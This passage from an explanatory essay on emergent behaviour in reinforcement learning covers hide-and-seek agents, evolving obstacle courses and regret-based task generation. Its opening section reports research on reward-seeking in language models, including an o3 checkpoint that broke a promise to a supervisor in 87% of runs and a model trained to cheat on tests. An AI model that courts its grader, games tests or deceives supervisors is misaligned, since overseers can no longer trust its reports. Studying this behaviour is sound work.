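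A rough calculation shows how such a line can arise. If the model sets $p$ through a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) and is trained by following the gradient of its reward, then while $p$ is small it grows at a rate of about $N g p^2$, where $N$ is the number of environments and $g = a - b$ is the current lead of reward-seeking. If the lead starts at 0.2 and shrinks with a time constant of 50 units of training, it adds up to 0.2 × 50 = 10 over the run. In that case $p$ grows large only if $10N$ exceeds $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is its starting value. A behaviour that initially appears in one attempt in 1,000 therefore needs about 100 environments, and one that appears in one attempt in 10,000 needs about 1,000.

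The result depends heavily on the learning rule. Under the replicator equation, growth is proportional to $p$ rather than $p^2$, so making the habit ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to the variety needed instead of multiplying it by ten. Growth proportional to $p^2$ also gives common habits a large advantage, since doubling $p$ makes it grow four times as fast. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this kind of "rich-get-richer" effect and how it depends on the model's state before reinforcement learning.

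*Physics of RL* repeats the exercise by simulation with up to 10,000 different environments. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and learning carries over more between points that are close together. The relation keeps roughly the same form whether the space has 4 dimensions or 100. The absolute numbers are not very informative, because the simulations were rescaled to make the different spaces comparable. The essay also calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve the reward-seeking version of it. It proposes testing the model on small language models, where experimenters can set the lead and directly measure how much learning carries over.

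Even if the mechanism is right, it favours general strategies, not reward-seeking in particular. A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and that some techniques help models with well-intended motivations score nearly as high.

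The motivation that training reinforces can matter as much as the score a model achieves. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers word the instructions so that a model that exploits a flaw in its grader is following them. Developers hope that training will then strengthen obedience to instructions without strengthening reward-seeking. Puria warns that training might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to certain kinds of environment, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen.

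### Does reward-seeking grow in real training?

A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed. They took saved copies, or checkpoints, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained each further on invented articles and textbooks. One version of these documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other version reversed the preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not have worked as well, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test.

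The researchers' own summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as a difference between two rates:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

Here $f$ is some feature of the output, and the other authority always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both and negative for one that follows the other authority.

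Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership. This comparison is an important control because all the gaps should have grown if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better.

A second experiment put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not finish its task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

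| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed the grader wanted honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the measure on models whose leanings they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, against 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 in which the cheating was less firmly established. Three other models were each trained to flatter a different authority, and on short programming tasks each showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it had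 been trained to flatter.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one run, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. It does not test the prediction about variety, which would require training otherwise identical models on narrower and broader sets of tasks.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. vigji did the work during a training course and released the code, documents and outputs, so others can check whether the attempt or the original claim is wrong.

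*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often Olmo 3 models remark that they are probably being tested. The rate differed roughly twofold between two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. Earlier stages of training also changed the rate, raising it in one case and lowering it in another. Reinforcement learning can therefore make Olmo models more alert to tests, but a model that notices a test does not necessarily side with the grader.

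The toy model could explain the failed replication if Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, or if Olmo reasoned about reward less often to begin with. Until someone measures both quantities, assumptions like these could make the model fit any result. For now, the evidence for a general tendency comes mainly from o3.

### Several learners at once

The toy model and the equation for language models under RLVR both describe a single learner training on tasks that do not adapt to it. Some of the mathematics still applies with many learners. The Price equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any population over any single round, provided the scores come from games against that round's opponents.

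Projecting further ahead requires knowing how scores change as the shares change. In the first example, suppose the trait is a way of exploiting trusting partners, and its score falls as such partners become scarce. Its score is then 0.62 − 0.2$x$, where $x$ is the trait's share, while everyone else still scores 0.5. At a share of 10% the trait scores 0.6, so the first step is the same as before. But at 60% the advantage is gone and the trait stops spreading, whereas the original projection put it above 90% by the 25th round. Measurements of one step cannot distinguish the two cases. In rock-paper-scissors, the shares keep circling the even mixture, the only point at which all three moves would hold steady.

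The prediction about variety might hold more strongly when an agent trains among other learners. A skill suited to one particular partner becomes less useful when that partner changes, so local skills may never catch up with general ones. But in a competitive game, a general strategy that everyone has adopted no longer gives anyone an advantage. No one has yet proved which effect is stronger.

A trait can become less common within every team and still become more common overall. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* splits the selection term of the Price equation into a part between groups and a part within them. For example, one team might have 80% cooperators and another of equal size 20%. Every member gets 5 points plus 5 times the team's share of cooperators, and each cooperator loses 1 point. If agents are copied in proportion to their scores,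 cooperators fall from 80% to 78% in the first team and from 20% to 17% in the second. They still rise from 50% to 52.9% of the whole population, because the first team scores higher and its members are copied more. Selection between teams adds 5.1 percentage points to the cooperators' share, and selection within teams subtracts 2.3.

This applies most directly to training schemes that replace weak agents with copies of strong ones. In these schemes, the designer can alter the balance by changing the reward. If every member of a team receives the team's average score, cooperators no longer score less than their teammates, and their share rises to 55.1% in the same round.

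## Experiments with learning agents in hand-built worlds

The replicator equation describes how a behaviour spreads once some agents have it, but not which behaviours will appear. To find out, researchers build a small world, fix its rules and let agents learn in it, preferably many times. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek.

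### Six stages of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated physical space with walls, rooms, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step the hiders get 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite score. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. No part of the reward depends on the boxes or ramps. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores.

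Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play and saw the following sequence in three independent runs. The counts are approximate.

| Stage | What changed | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move ramps up to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
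| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride to the fort on top of a box | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes they are not using | Later still |

Each team's strategy changed which behaviours earned the other team reward. While the hiders only ran, a seeker had little use for a ramp. Once the hiders sheltered in locked forts, the seekers lost a point at almost every step, so a seeker that happened to get over the wall did far better than the rest, and training reinforced the actions that had taken it there. The hiders then benefited from hauling the ramps away. Before the seekers could climb, this would only have used up preparation time.

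Baker and colleagues believed that ramp defence would be the last stage, since it seemed to leave the seekers without tools. They had overlooked that their simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they are not touching the ground. Grabbing binds an agent to the nearest object, so a seeker can push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and propel itself, and the box moves along underneath. The seekers discovered this some 270 million games after ramp defence, so anyone who had stopped watching 300 million games into training would have concluded that the agents had finished learning.

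Nobody could have identified the final stage from the score either. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These measurements show that behaviour has changed but cannot by themselves rule out strategy cycling.

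### Which conditions mattered

A learning algorithm collects a batch of experience before each update to the policy. In the tests of batch size, agents trained with the standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play needed 132 million games to reach ramp defence, rather more than the number in the table. Halving the batch made little difference. With 16,000 or 8,000 stretches, the agents never reached ramp defence.

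The results also depended on the critic, a second network that predicts an agent's future reward and guides the updates to its policy but takes no part in play. In the main experiment, the critic received information about the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what its agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past ramp use, so the hiders did not learn to defend themselves against it.

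Baker and colleagues also tested less varied arenas. With random walls and rooms, all six stages emerged even when each team had only one agent and every game had seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages and one-agent teams only two. Baker and colleagues read this as evidence that randomisation helps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because removing the walls also takes away ready-made sides for a fort.

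Other changes produced different behaviour. In a simpler arena where nobody could lock the ramp, the hiders dragged it into their room before blocking the doors. In another game, seekers scored by collecting food and hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner, and then boxed them in. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

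These comparisons show what the stages depended on in this arena, but they are poor evidence that agents in another world would go through the same stages. Box surfing depends on a flaw in one simulator, and ramp defence took a different form when the locks changed. The autocurriculum itself may carry over, for as long as the rules allow new counter-strategies. Baker and colleagues thought that this arena would probably not produce a seventh stage.

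### Did the agents learn anything general?

To test whether the skills transferred, Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with ones that started from scratch and with curiosity-driven agents, which had previously been rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely visited.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the curiosity-driven agents and those that started from scratch on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-driven agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same score as agents that started from scratch but took a little longer, even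 though they had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse them.

Agents from later stages were not consistently better learners. Agents from the last stage were 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and finding their way back, which suggests that their memory had improved. But agents from the first stage had not yet used tools and still did about as well as the others on the two building tasks. The six stages therefore reflect adaptation to particular opponents more than growth in general ability.

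A weakness of curiosity was that the designer had to decide in advance which kinds of novelty to reward. The agents moved boxes a great deal when they were rewarded only for new box positions, and far less when they were rewarded for novelty in anything they could observe. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the opponents gave the agents a reason to use the boxes.

### Worlds without a reward

Unlike hide-and-seek, the simulated world in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) has no score. It is in the tradition of Tierra and Polyworld, simulations from the early 1990s in which digital organisms competed to survive, but it is much larger. It has held more than 60,000 agents at once, each with its own small neural network, and its square grids range from 64 to 1,024 cells a side.

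An agent needs water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some energy and water. Biomass is the material bodies are made of. Its total amount never changes, so an agent must collect a surplus before it can reproduce, and it leaves all its biomass on the ground when it dies. A child receives a copy of its parent's network with random noise added to the weights. The networks do not learn during an agent's lifetime and have no memory. Behaviour changes only because some agents leave more descendants than others.

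The most instructive results come from a world with a beach. Agents in the sea multiply at first, but some wander onto land, fail to find their way back and die of thirst, leaving their biomass there. In a typical run on a 256-cell grid, the sea steadily lost biomass this way until the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. This collapse is emergent in both senses of the word, because nobody designed it and no single agent's behaviour would have revealed it.

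Agents with a compass could escape it. After about 150,000 steps in one run, some of them began to walk inland, eat and return to the water, and within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as having happened when the loose biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran each combination of grid size and sensors four times, for up to two million steps:

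| Cells per side | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs are very few, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 more at two of the grid sizes. At any given moment, a population that had not yet begun to mine was about six times as likely to begin on a 512-cell grid as on a 128-cell one. It was also about 35 times as likely to begin with a compass as without one.

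The shape of the land also affected whether agents learned to mine. On 512-cell grids, agents with a compass mined in every run on an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, but in only two of four runs around a lake. The compass makes mining much more likely, but it is not necessary in every terrain, since three of the four island populations learned to mine without it.

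### One large world or many small ones

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds do better only because chance variations average out in them. They divided the same total area and number of initial agents into 4 worlds of 512 cells a side, 16 of 256, or 64 of 128. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones. In the smallest worlds it was unreliable, and many populations died out. Averaging alone would have given similar rates in all three cases.

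Bejjani and colleagues conclude that scale alters the underlying ecology, but their results could also arise because a larger world offers more chances to make a discovery and spread it. If agents in an area of 128 by 128 cells have a 30% chance of discovering mining, sixteen such areas joined together have a 99.7% chance of at least one discovery, and the successful agents' descendants can spread to the rest. Separate worlds cannot share a discovery in this way. Bejjani and colleagues themselves point out that larger populations try out more mutations and are less likely to die out.

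The tests of other settings support this reading. Starting a 256-cell world with 128 agents or with 8,192 made no significant difference, because within 50,000 steps the population had settled at roughly the size the available food could support. With more biomass at the start, mining appeared more consistently and fewer populations died out. The number of agents the world can sustain therefore seems to be what matters. Bejjani and colleagues found the necessary sizes by running the simulations, which doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted them.

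A second set of experiments took place in an ocean world where agents could attack one another. Some populations could see the surrounding 7 by 7 cells and others were blind. On 512-cell grids, the sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents and the blind ones 7,300. Sighted agents moved less and ate more. They attacked a third as often, but killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents.

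The evidence for improved foraging is convincing because several measures support it. The evidence for predation is weaker. On 128-cell grids, blind agents killed slightly more per attack than sighted ones. Bejjani and colleagues noticed that blind agents sometimes crowd together, and in a crowd even a random attack is likely to hit another agent. Accurate attacks also do not show that the attackers were seeking food.

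### Does a racing drone have a model of its rivals?

Competition can produce tactics in physical machines as well. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones in simulation and then ran the learned policies on real drones. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its opponent and 50 for completing a lap in the lead, with small deductions for crashes and abrupt manoeuvres. The drones overtook and blocked each other, although neither behaviour had its own reward.

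Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones for four-drone races and then examined what the critic had learned. They took moments from a real race, kept the rivals in place and calculated the reward the critic predicted for many alternative positions of the drone. Predicted reward was low near a rival and along the path the rival was about to fly. Geles and colleagues suggest that the drones had implicitly learned a world model of their interactions.

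This is fair in the broad sense of a world model, since the critic's prediction reflects how the scene will change, but it does not imply that the critic models the rivals as agents that make choices. The drone observes each rival's position and velocity. At 20 metres per second, a rival covers 40 centimetres between one control decision and the next, so a place one metre ahead of it becomes dangerous within a twentieth of a second. Extending the rival's current motion in a straight line would produce much the same map, and so would replacing the rival with a thrown ball. The reward function penalises both collisions and flying too close, which is enough to explain why the drone avoids rivals.

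Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used a stricter method in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* to study the critic of a single agent in a game like a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. A critic that only associated diamonds with reward would predict more reward whenever a diamond was in view. Naderi and colleagues added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe separately, left everything else unchanged, and excluded cases where the agent could have made the pickaxe. In 95.6% of cases the critic's prediction was highest when both were present, so it had learned the rule that connects them.

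For the drones, a comparable test would keep every position and velocity the same and change only something that affects what a rival will do next. The experimenters could move the gate the rival is heading for, or replace a rival that gives way with one that does not. The networks have a memory, so in principle they could use a rival's earlier behaviour to tell the two kinds apart. If the region of low predicted reward moved accordingly, that would be evidence that the critic models the rival's policy, but it would not show that the drone's own policy, which controls its flight, does so too.

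Geles and colleagues tested the policy itself in two other experiments. In one, two drones flew in circles, with one 0.5 metres above the other. Lower drones that had trained with a simulation of the air that propellers push down moved ahead of the upper drone to escape its wake. Those that had trained without this simulation stayed near or behind the upper drone, or drifted further back. The training differed only in the simulated airflow, so the comparison is good evidence that the policy had learned one physical effect of a nearby drone.

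In the other experiment, four drones that had always trained together avoided one another almost perfectly. When copies of one of them raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the course on average. The original four had settled on racing lines that fitted together, so each could avoid collisions without predicting much. Drones that trained against a varied pool of opponents, including their own earlier versions, completed about 90% in races of four, though this fell to 56% with eight drones. The variety made them less dependent on particular partners, perhaps by giving them a better model of other drones or perhaps just by making them more cautious.

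### Longer tasks: multi-agent Craftax

In the survival game Craftax, players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine floors. This can take tens of thousands of steps, whereas a game of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps and a race about 16 seconds. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game for several players. After a billion steps of training, the agents earned less than 15% of the maximum reward, and each agent earned less as the number of agents increased. The decline was smaller when each agent received its own reward instead of a shared one, probably because a shared reward makes it hard to work out whose action earned it.

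In a cooperative version, only the Miner can dig for stone, only the Forager can gather food and water, and the Warrior is the best fighter. All three share every reward and can trade. With one of the three learning methods that Al Omari and colleagues tried, the Warrior regularly made stone swords, which require stone from the Miner. The agents had therefore learned to trade usefully, though the designers had provided trading actions and rewards that depended on trade. Of the three methods, this one produced the most trading and the lowest final total score.

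Most of the trained agents died of hunger or thirst. The harm from failing to pass on food comes many steps later, which makes it hard to learn from. When Al Omari and colleagues added a small immediate reward for gaining food or water and a matching penalty for losing it, scores rose noticeably. More training helped much less, raising the score by only 2% of the maximum between one billion and five billion steps. At the end, fewer than 2% of games reached the third floor.

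In a simpler version of the game, agents helped one another although nobody had designed them to cooperate or given them an incentive to. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, placed four agents in the same world, each with its own reward. Agents had built the crafting table they were using less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they picked one of the four agents' tables at random. Building a second table earns nothing, so it makes sense for an agent to use whichever table is nearby.

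Ye and colleagues also tested whether agents learn by watching an expert, and found no benefit. The test was unlikely to detect one, because agents that could not see the expert already managed 15.4 of the game's 22 achievements, almost as many as the expert's 15.8.

Competition did not help here either, so it is evidently not enough by itself to produce an autocurriculum. When Ye and colleagues gave agents 1 point for attacking another agent and took half a point from the victim, the number of achievements fell. Fighting may have been an easier way to score, because an attack earned as many points as an achievement and an agent could repeat it, whereas beating the opponents in hide-and-seek required new uses of the available tools.

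The poor results in Craftax reflect the learning methods more than any general limit on AI. In February, *CODE-SHARP* (2026), which tests on the single-player game, reported that no known algorithm trained on it had got beyond the first four levels. By November, Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, had used AI coding agents to write a program that reached the last floor in about half of 2,048 new worlds and defeated the final boss in 28%. When the coding agents judged each version only by whole games, the program reached the last floor less than 1% of the time. It improved once they could test changes floor by floor and restart from saved positions. The coding agents could also read the game's source code, unlike agents that learn by playing, and the program had no teammates to feed or trade with.

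## Experiments in which the tasks and worlds are generated during training

After six stages, the hide-and-seek agents had probably found most of the strategies their arena allowed. One way to keep producing new behaviour is to have a program generate new tasks and worlds during training and select them according to what the agents can currently do. The selection matters because most random tasks teach an agent very little. If it always succeeds at a task, it has nothing left to learn from it, and if it always fails, it can't tell which actions were better.

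### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, gave every environment its own agent. The agent is a simulated two-legged walker that earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. The environment is an obstacle course described by a few numbers, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats a loop:

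1. The program copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and randomly alters them. It discards a new course if the walker assigned to it scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and it favours courses unlike earlier ones.
2. Each walker practises on its own course.
3. The program tries walkers on one another's courses, and if a newcomer does better than the current walker, a copy of it takes over.

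The walkers never meet, so they affect one another only through these transfers. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. The program copied it to a course with stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up, and then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training there, the upright walker scored 349, while the kneeling walker scored 309 after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved no courses at the highest of their three difficulty levels.

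The POET experiments also tested whether the same learning method could solve POET's courses without POET. Walkers trained from scratch on three of the courses reached best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counts as success. They had learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. A curriculum that used the same amount of computation and led gradually from flat ground to the target course often solved the easier courses but not the harder ones. This is good evidence that detours through other courses help. However, the comparison favours POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved, and POET cannot be relied on to reach a target that someone else has chosen.

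A few numbers can describe only a limited range of courses, so in *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) small evolving networks draw the terrain instead. A course counts as new if the existing walkers rank in a new order on it. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high stumps. To measure progress, the researchers counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far and that the system later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the new version's was still rising at 60,000. The richer terrain probably explains most of the difference, since on the old terrain the new measure of novelty produced no more variety than the old one. Wang and colleagues expect the new version's count to level off eventually too, because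 the range of possible courses is still limited.

### Why high regret selects tasks that are hard but solvable

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit only one kind of task. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing tasks by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the score of the agent that the designers want to train, called the protagonist. Since the best achievable score is usually unknown, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its score instead. A third network, the adversary, builds the tasks. The adversary and the antagonist each receive the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's as their reward, and the protagonist receives the negative of that difference.

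Suppose the adversary can build three tasks, each worth 1 point if solved:

| Task | Antagonist succeeds | Protagonist succeeds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Winding maze | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would wall in the goal. One that chose at random would spend two thirds of the training on tasks that teach almost nothing. An adversary that maximises regret chooses the winding maze, because the antagonist's success shows that it can be solved. Once the protagonist solves it as often as the antagonist does, 80% of the time, the regret is zero and the adversary has to find something harder.

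Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if this game reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist respond optimally as a team. Training may not reach such an equilibrium, so they tested the agents on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail and none for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. PAIRED underestimates regret when both agents fail a solvable maze, because its estimate is then zero.

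Many later methods do without the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own record. *TRACED* (2025) describes the two usual estimates. One treats the agent's highest score so far on a task as the best achievable, and the other averages how far results exceeded the agent's predictions. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that such estimates tracked the agent's success rate and not its regret, so agents spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered. They trained instead on tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) gives the score for selecting these tasks as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Researchers call this score "learnability", but it is not the learnability condition in the definition of open-endedness. In the example it is about 0.05 for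 the open room, 0.16 for the winding maze and 0 for the walled-in goal, so the maze ranks first, as it does under regret, and no second agent is needed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects its levels this way.

Neither score distinguishes tasks that are hard to learn from tasks whose outcome depends on luck. Suppose a goal lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. An agent that picks at random has a regret of 0.5, which training cannot reduce for both positions of the goal, and a learnability score of 0.25, the highest possible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that a generator which maximises regret can get stuck on such tasks while the agent could still improve on others, and introduced a method that lets the agent keep learning on those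 others. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, particularly in larger environments, and introduces an estimate that identifies them better.

When other agents are present, the generator has to choose them as well. A racing agent might have mastered rival A on a narrow track and rival B on a wide one, but have a regret of 0.5 in the other two combinations. Each track and each rival would then have an average regret of 0.25, so choosing them separately would not favour the combinations the agent has yet to master. Samvelyan developed a method, MAESTRO, that chooses the environment and the other agent as a pair.

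### Language models that judge what is interesting

A task can be at the right level of difficulty and still be pointless. An agent in a game like Minecraft might succeed only some of the time at collecting seven, eight or nine logs, and a generator that selects tasks only by success rate could keep setting such tasks forever. Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of human data, can filter out these tasks because they have learned human ideas of what is interesting. The generator can prompt a language model with a list of what the agent has already mastered and have it choose a worthwhile next task from a set of candidates. It can then use the agent's success rate to remove tasks that are too easy or too hard.

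Voyager, an early system of this kind, plays Minecraft. A language model proposes the next task, and the system writes code to carry it out, revising the code until it works. The system then saves the working code in a library for use in later tasks. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

Hughes and colleagues call a judge inside the system a "proxy observer", because it stands in for the people who will eventually assess the results. Such a judge may steer the search away from anything that people treat as dull in their writing. Its approval is not independent evidence that people would find the results interesting, because the system selected those results for that approval.

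### XLand and AdA

DeepMind generated tasks on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world for one to three players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, describes each task as a landscape with movable objects, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals were built from simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

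Before the agent trained on a task, the program let both the agent and a player that acted at random try it ten times. It kept the task only if the agent seldom scored very high but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The thresholds changed during training, as the program copied and altered the settings of the most successful agents.

Each agent in the final generation trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). These agents could play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not seen in training. On unfamiliar tasks, they often moved objects around until they reached a rewarding state and then stopped. Their observations did not include the reward, so they must have recognised the goal from what they saw. They also used objects to make ramps and to block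 lines of sight. Nobody had programmed or directly rewarded these behaviours. DeepMind cautioned that the behaviours often looked accidental, although they occurred consistently.

AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained in a version of XLand with extra rules, some of them hidden. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent had several tries at each task and remembered earlier ones, so it could experiment and use what it learned in later tries. More than $10^{40}$ tasks were possible, and the training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

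DeepMind compared uniform draws from the pool with two filters. One compared the agent with a player that did nothing, and the other kept a store of tasks with high estimated regret. Both filters clearly beat uniform draws, and the regret-based one did best, especially when the agent had many tries. Each result came from a single training run. In a test task where combining the wrong objects led to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations, found one that worked and then repeated it more efficiently. On 30 handwritten tasks, it improved from one try to the next about as fast as human players.

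The evidence for division of labour is less convincing. Two copies of AdA did much better together than one copy with a partner that acted at random, and DeepMind took this as a sign that the two copies were sharing the work. But two competent agents can also do better without any coordination. If each has an independent 50% chance of completing a task in time, at least one will succeed 75% of the time.

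DeepMind's experiments also fit the explanation that AdA's new abilities levelled off after about a month because the tasks and the network were too limited. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks scored lower than those trained on 25 billion, and the larger of two networks gained more from the larger pool. The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because they all recombine a limited set of objects, conditions and rules.

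### An attacker that designs the scenarios

*Learning an Adversarial World Model for Automated Curriculum Generation in MARL* (Hill, 2025) trains a generator, the attacker, against a team of four defenders. The defenders move along the bottom of a grid with ten lanes, while the attacker creates enemies at the top and chooses each one's lane, health, speed and other properties. Stronger enemies use more energy, and only the limit on the attacker's energy keeps the game winnable. The attacker earns reward when the defenders lose, so it is the kind of adversary that PAIRED was meant to improve on.

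The attacker, which Hill calls a generative world model, is a policy that creates enemies and is never trained on prediction. It may contain an implicit world model, but the study does not test for one.

After 500 games, Hill measured how often four tactics appeared. Defenders "spread" if they all stayed in different lanes for five steps and "focused" if at least three shared a lane for two steps. The attacker "flanked" by creating enemies on both sides almost at once, and used a "tandem" by sending two enemies down one lane in succession. These are the shares of games in which each tactic appeared:

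| Tactic | Trained together | Both sides random | Trained against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | 92.6% | 0.8% | 13.2% |
| Focusing | 81.4% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| Flanking | 94.0% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| Tandem | 98.2% | 6.7% | 21.2% |

Games between trained agents lasted 83 steps on average and random games only 19, so the trained agents had more time to use each tactic. Even per step, they flanked about nine times as often as the random attacker and used tandems about 20 times as often. The random baseline for spreading is harder to interpret. It was below 1%, although four defenders placed at random in ten lanes would all be in different lanes about half the time. The low rate probably reflects where the defenders start and how quickly random games end, and defenders that simply drifted apart could easily exceed it.

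The results in the last column suggest that mutual adaptation matters, though all the results come from one training run. Hill also claims that the attacker supplies an endless stream of new scenarios, but reports no measurement to support this. Hill defined the four tactics to check behaviour already seen in the trained agents, and did not test whether more tactics appeared later. The defenders' survival time rose and fell during training, which Hill interprets as an arms race, but the agents could also have been cycling through the same strategies. Playing late defenders against early attackers would help distinguish the two.

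### Competing cellular automata

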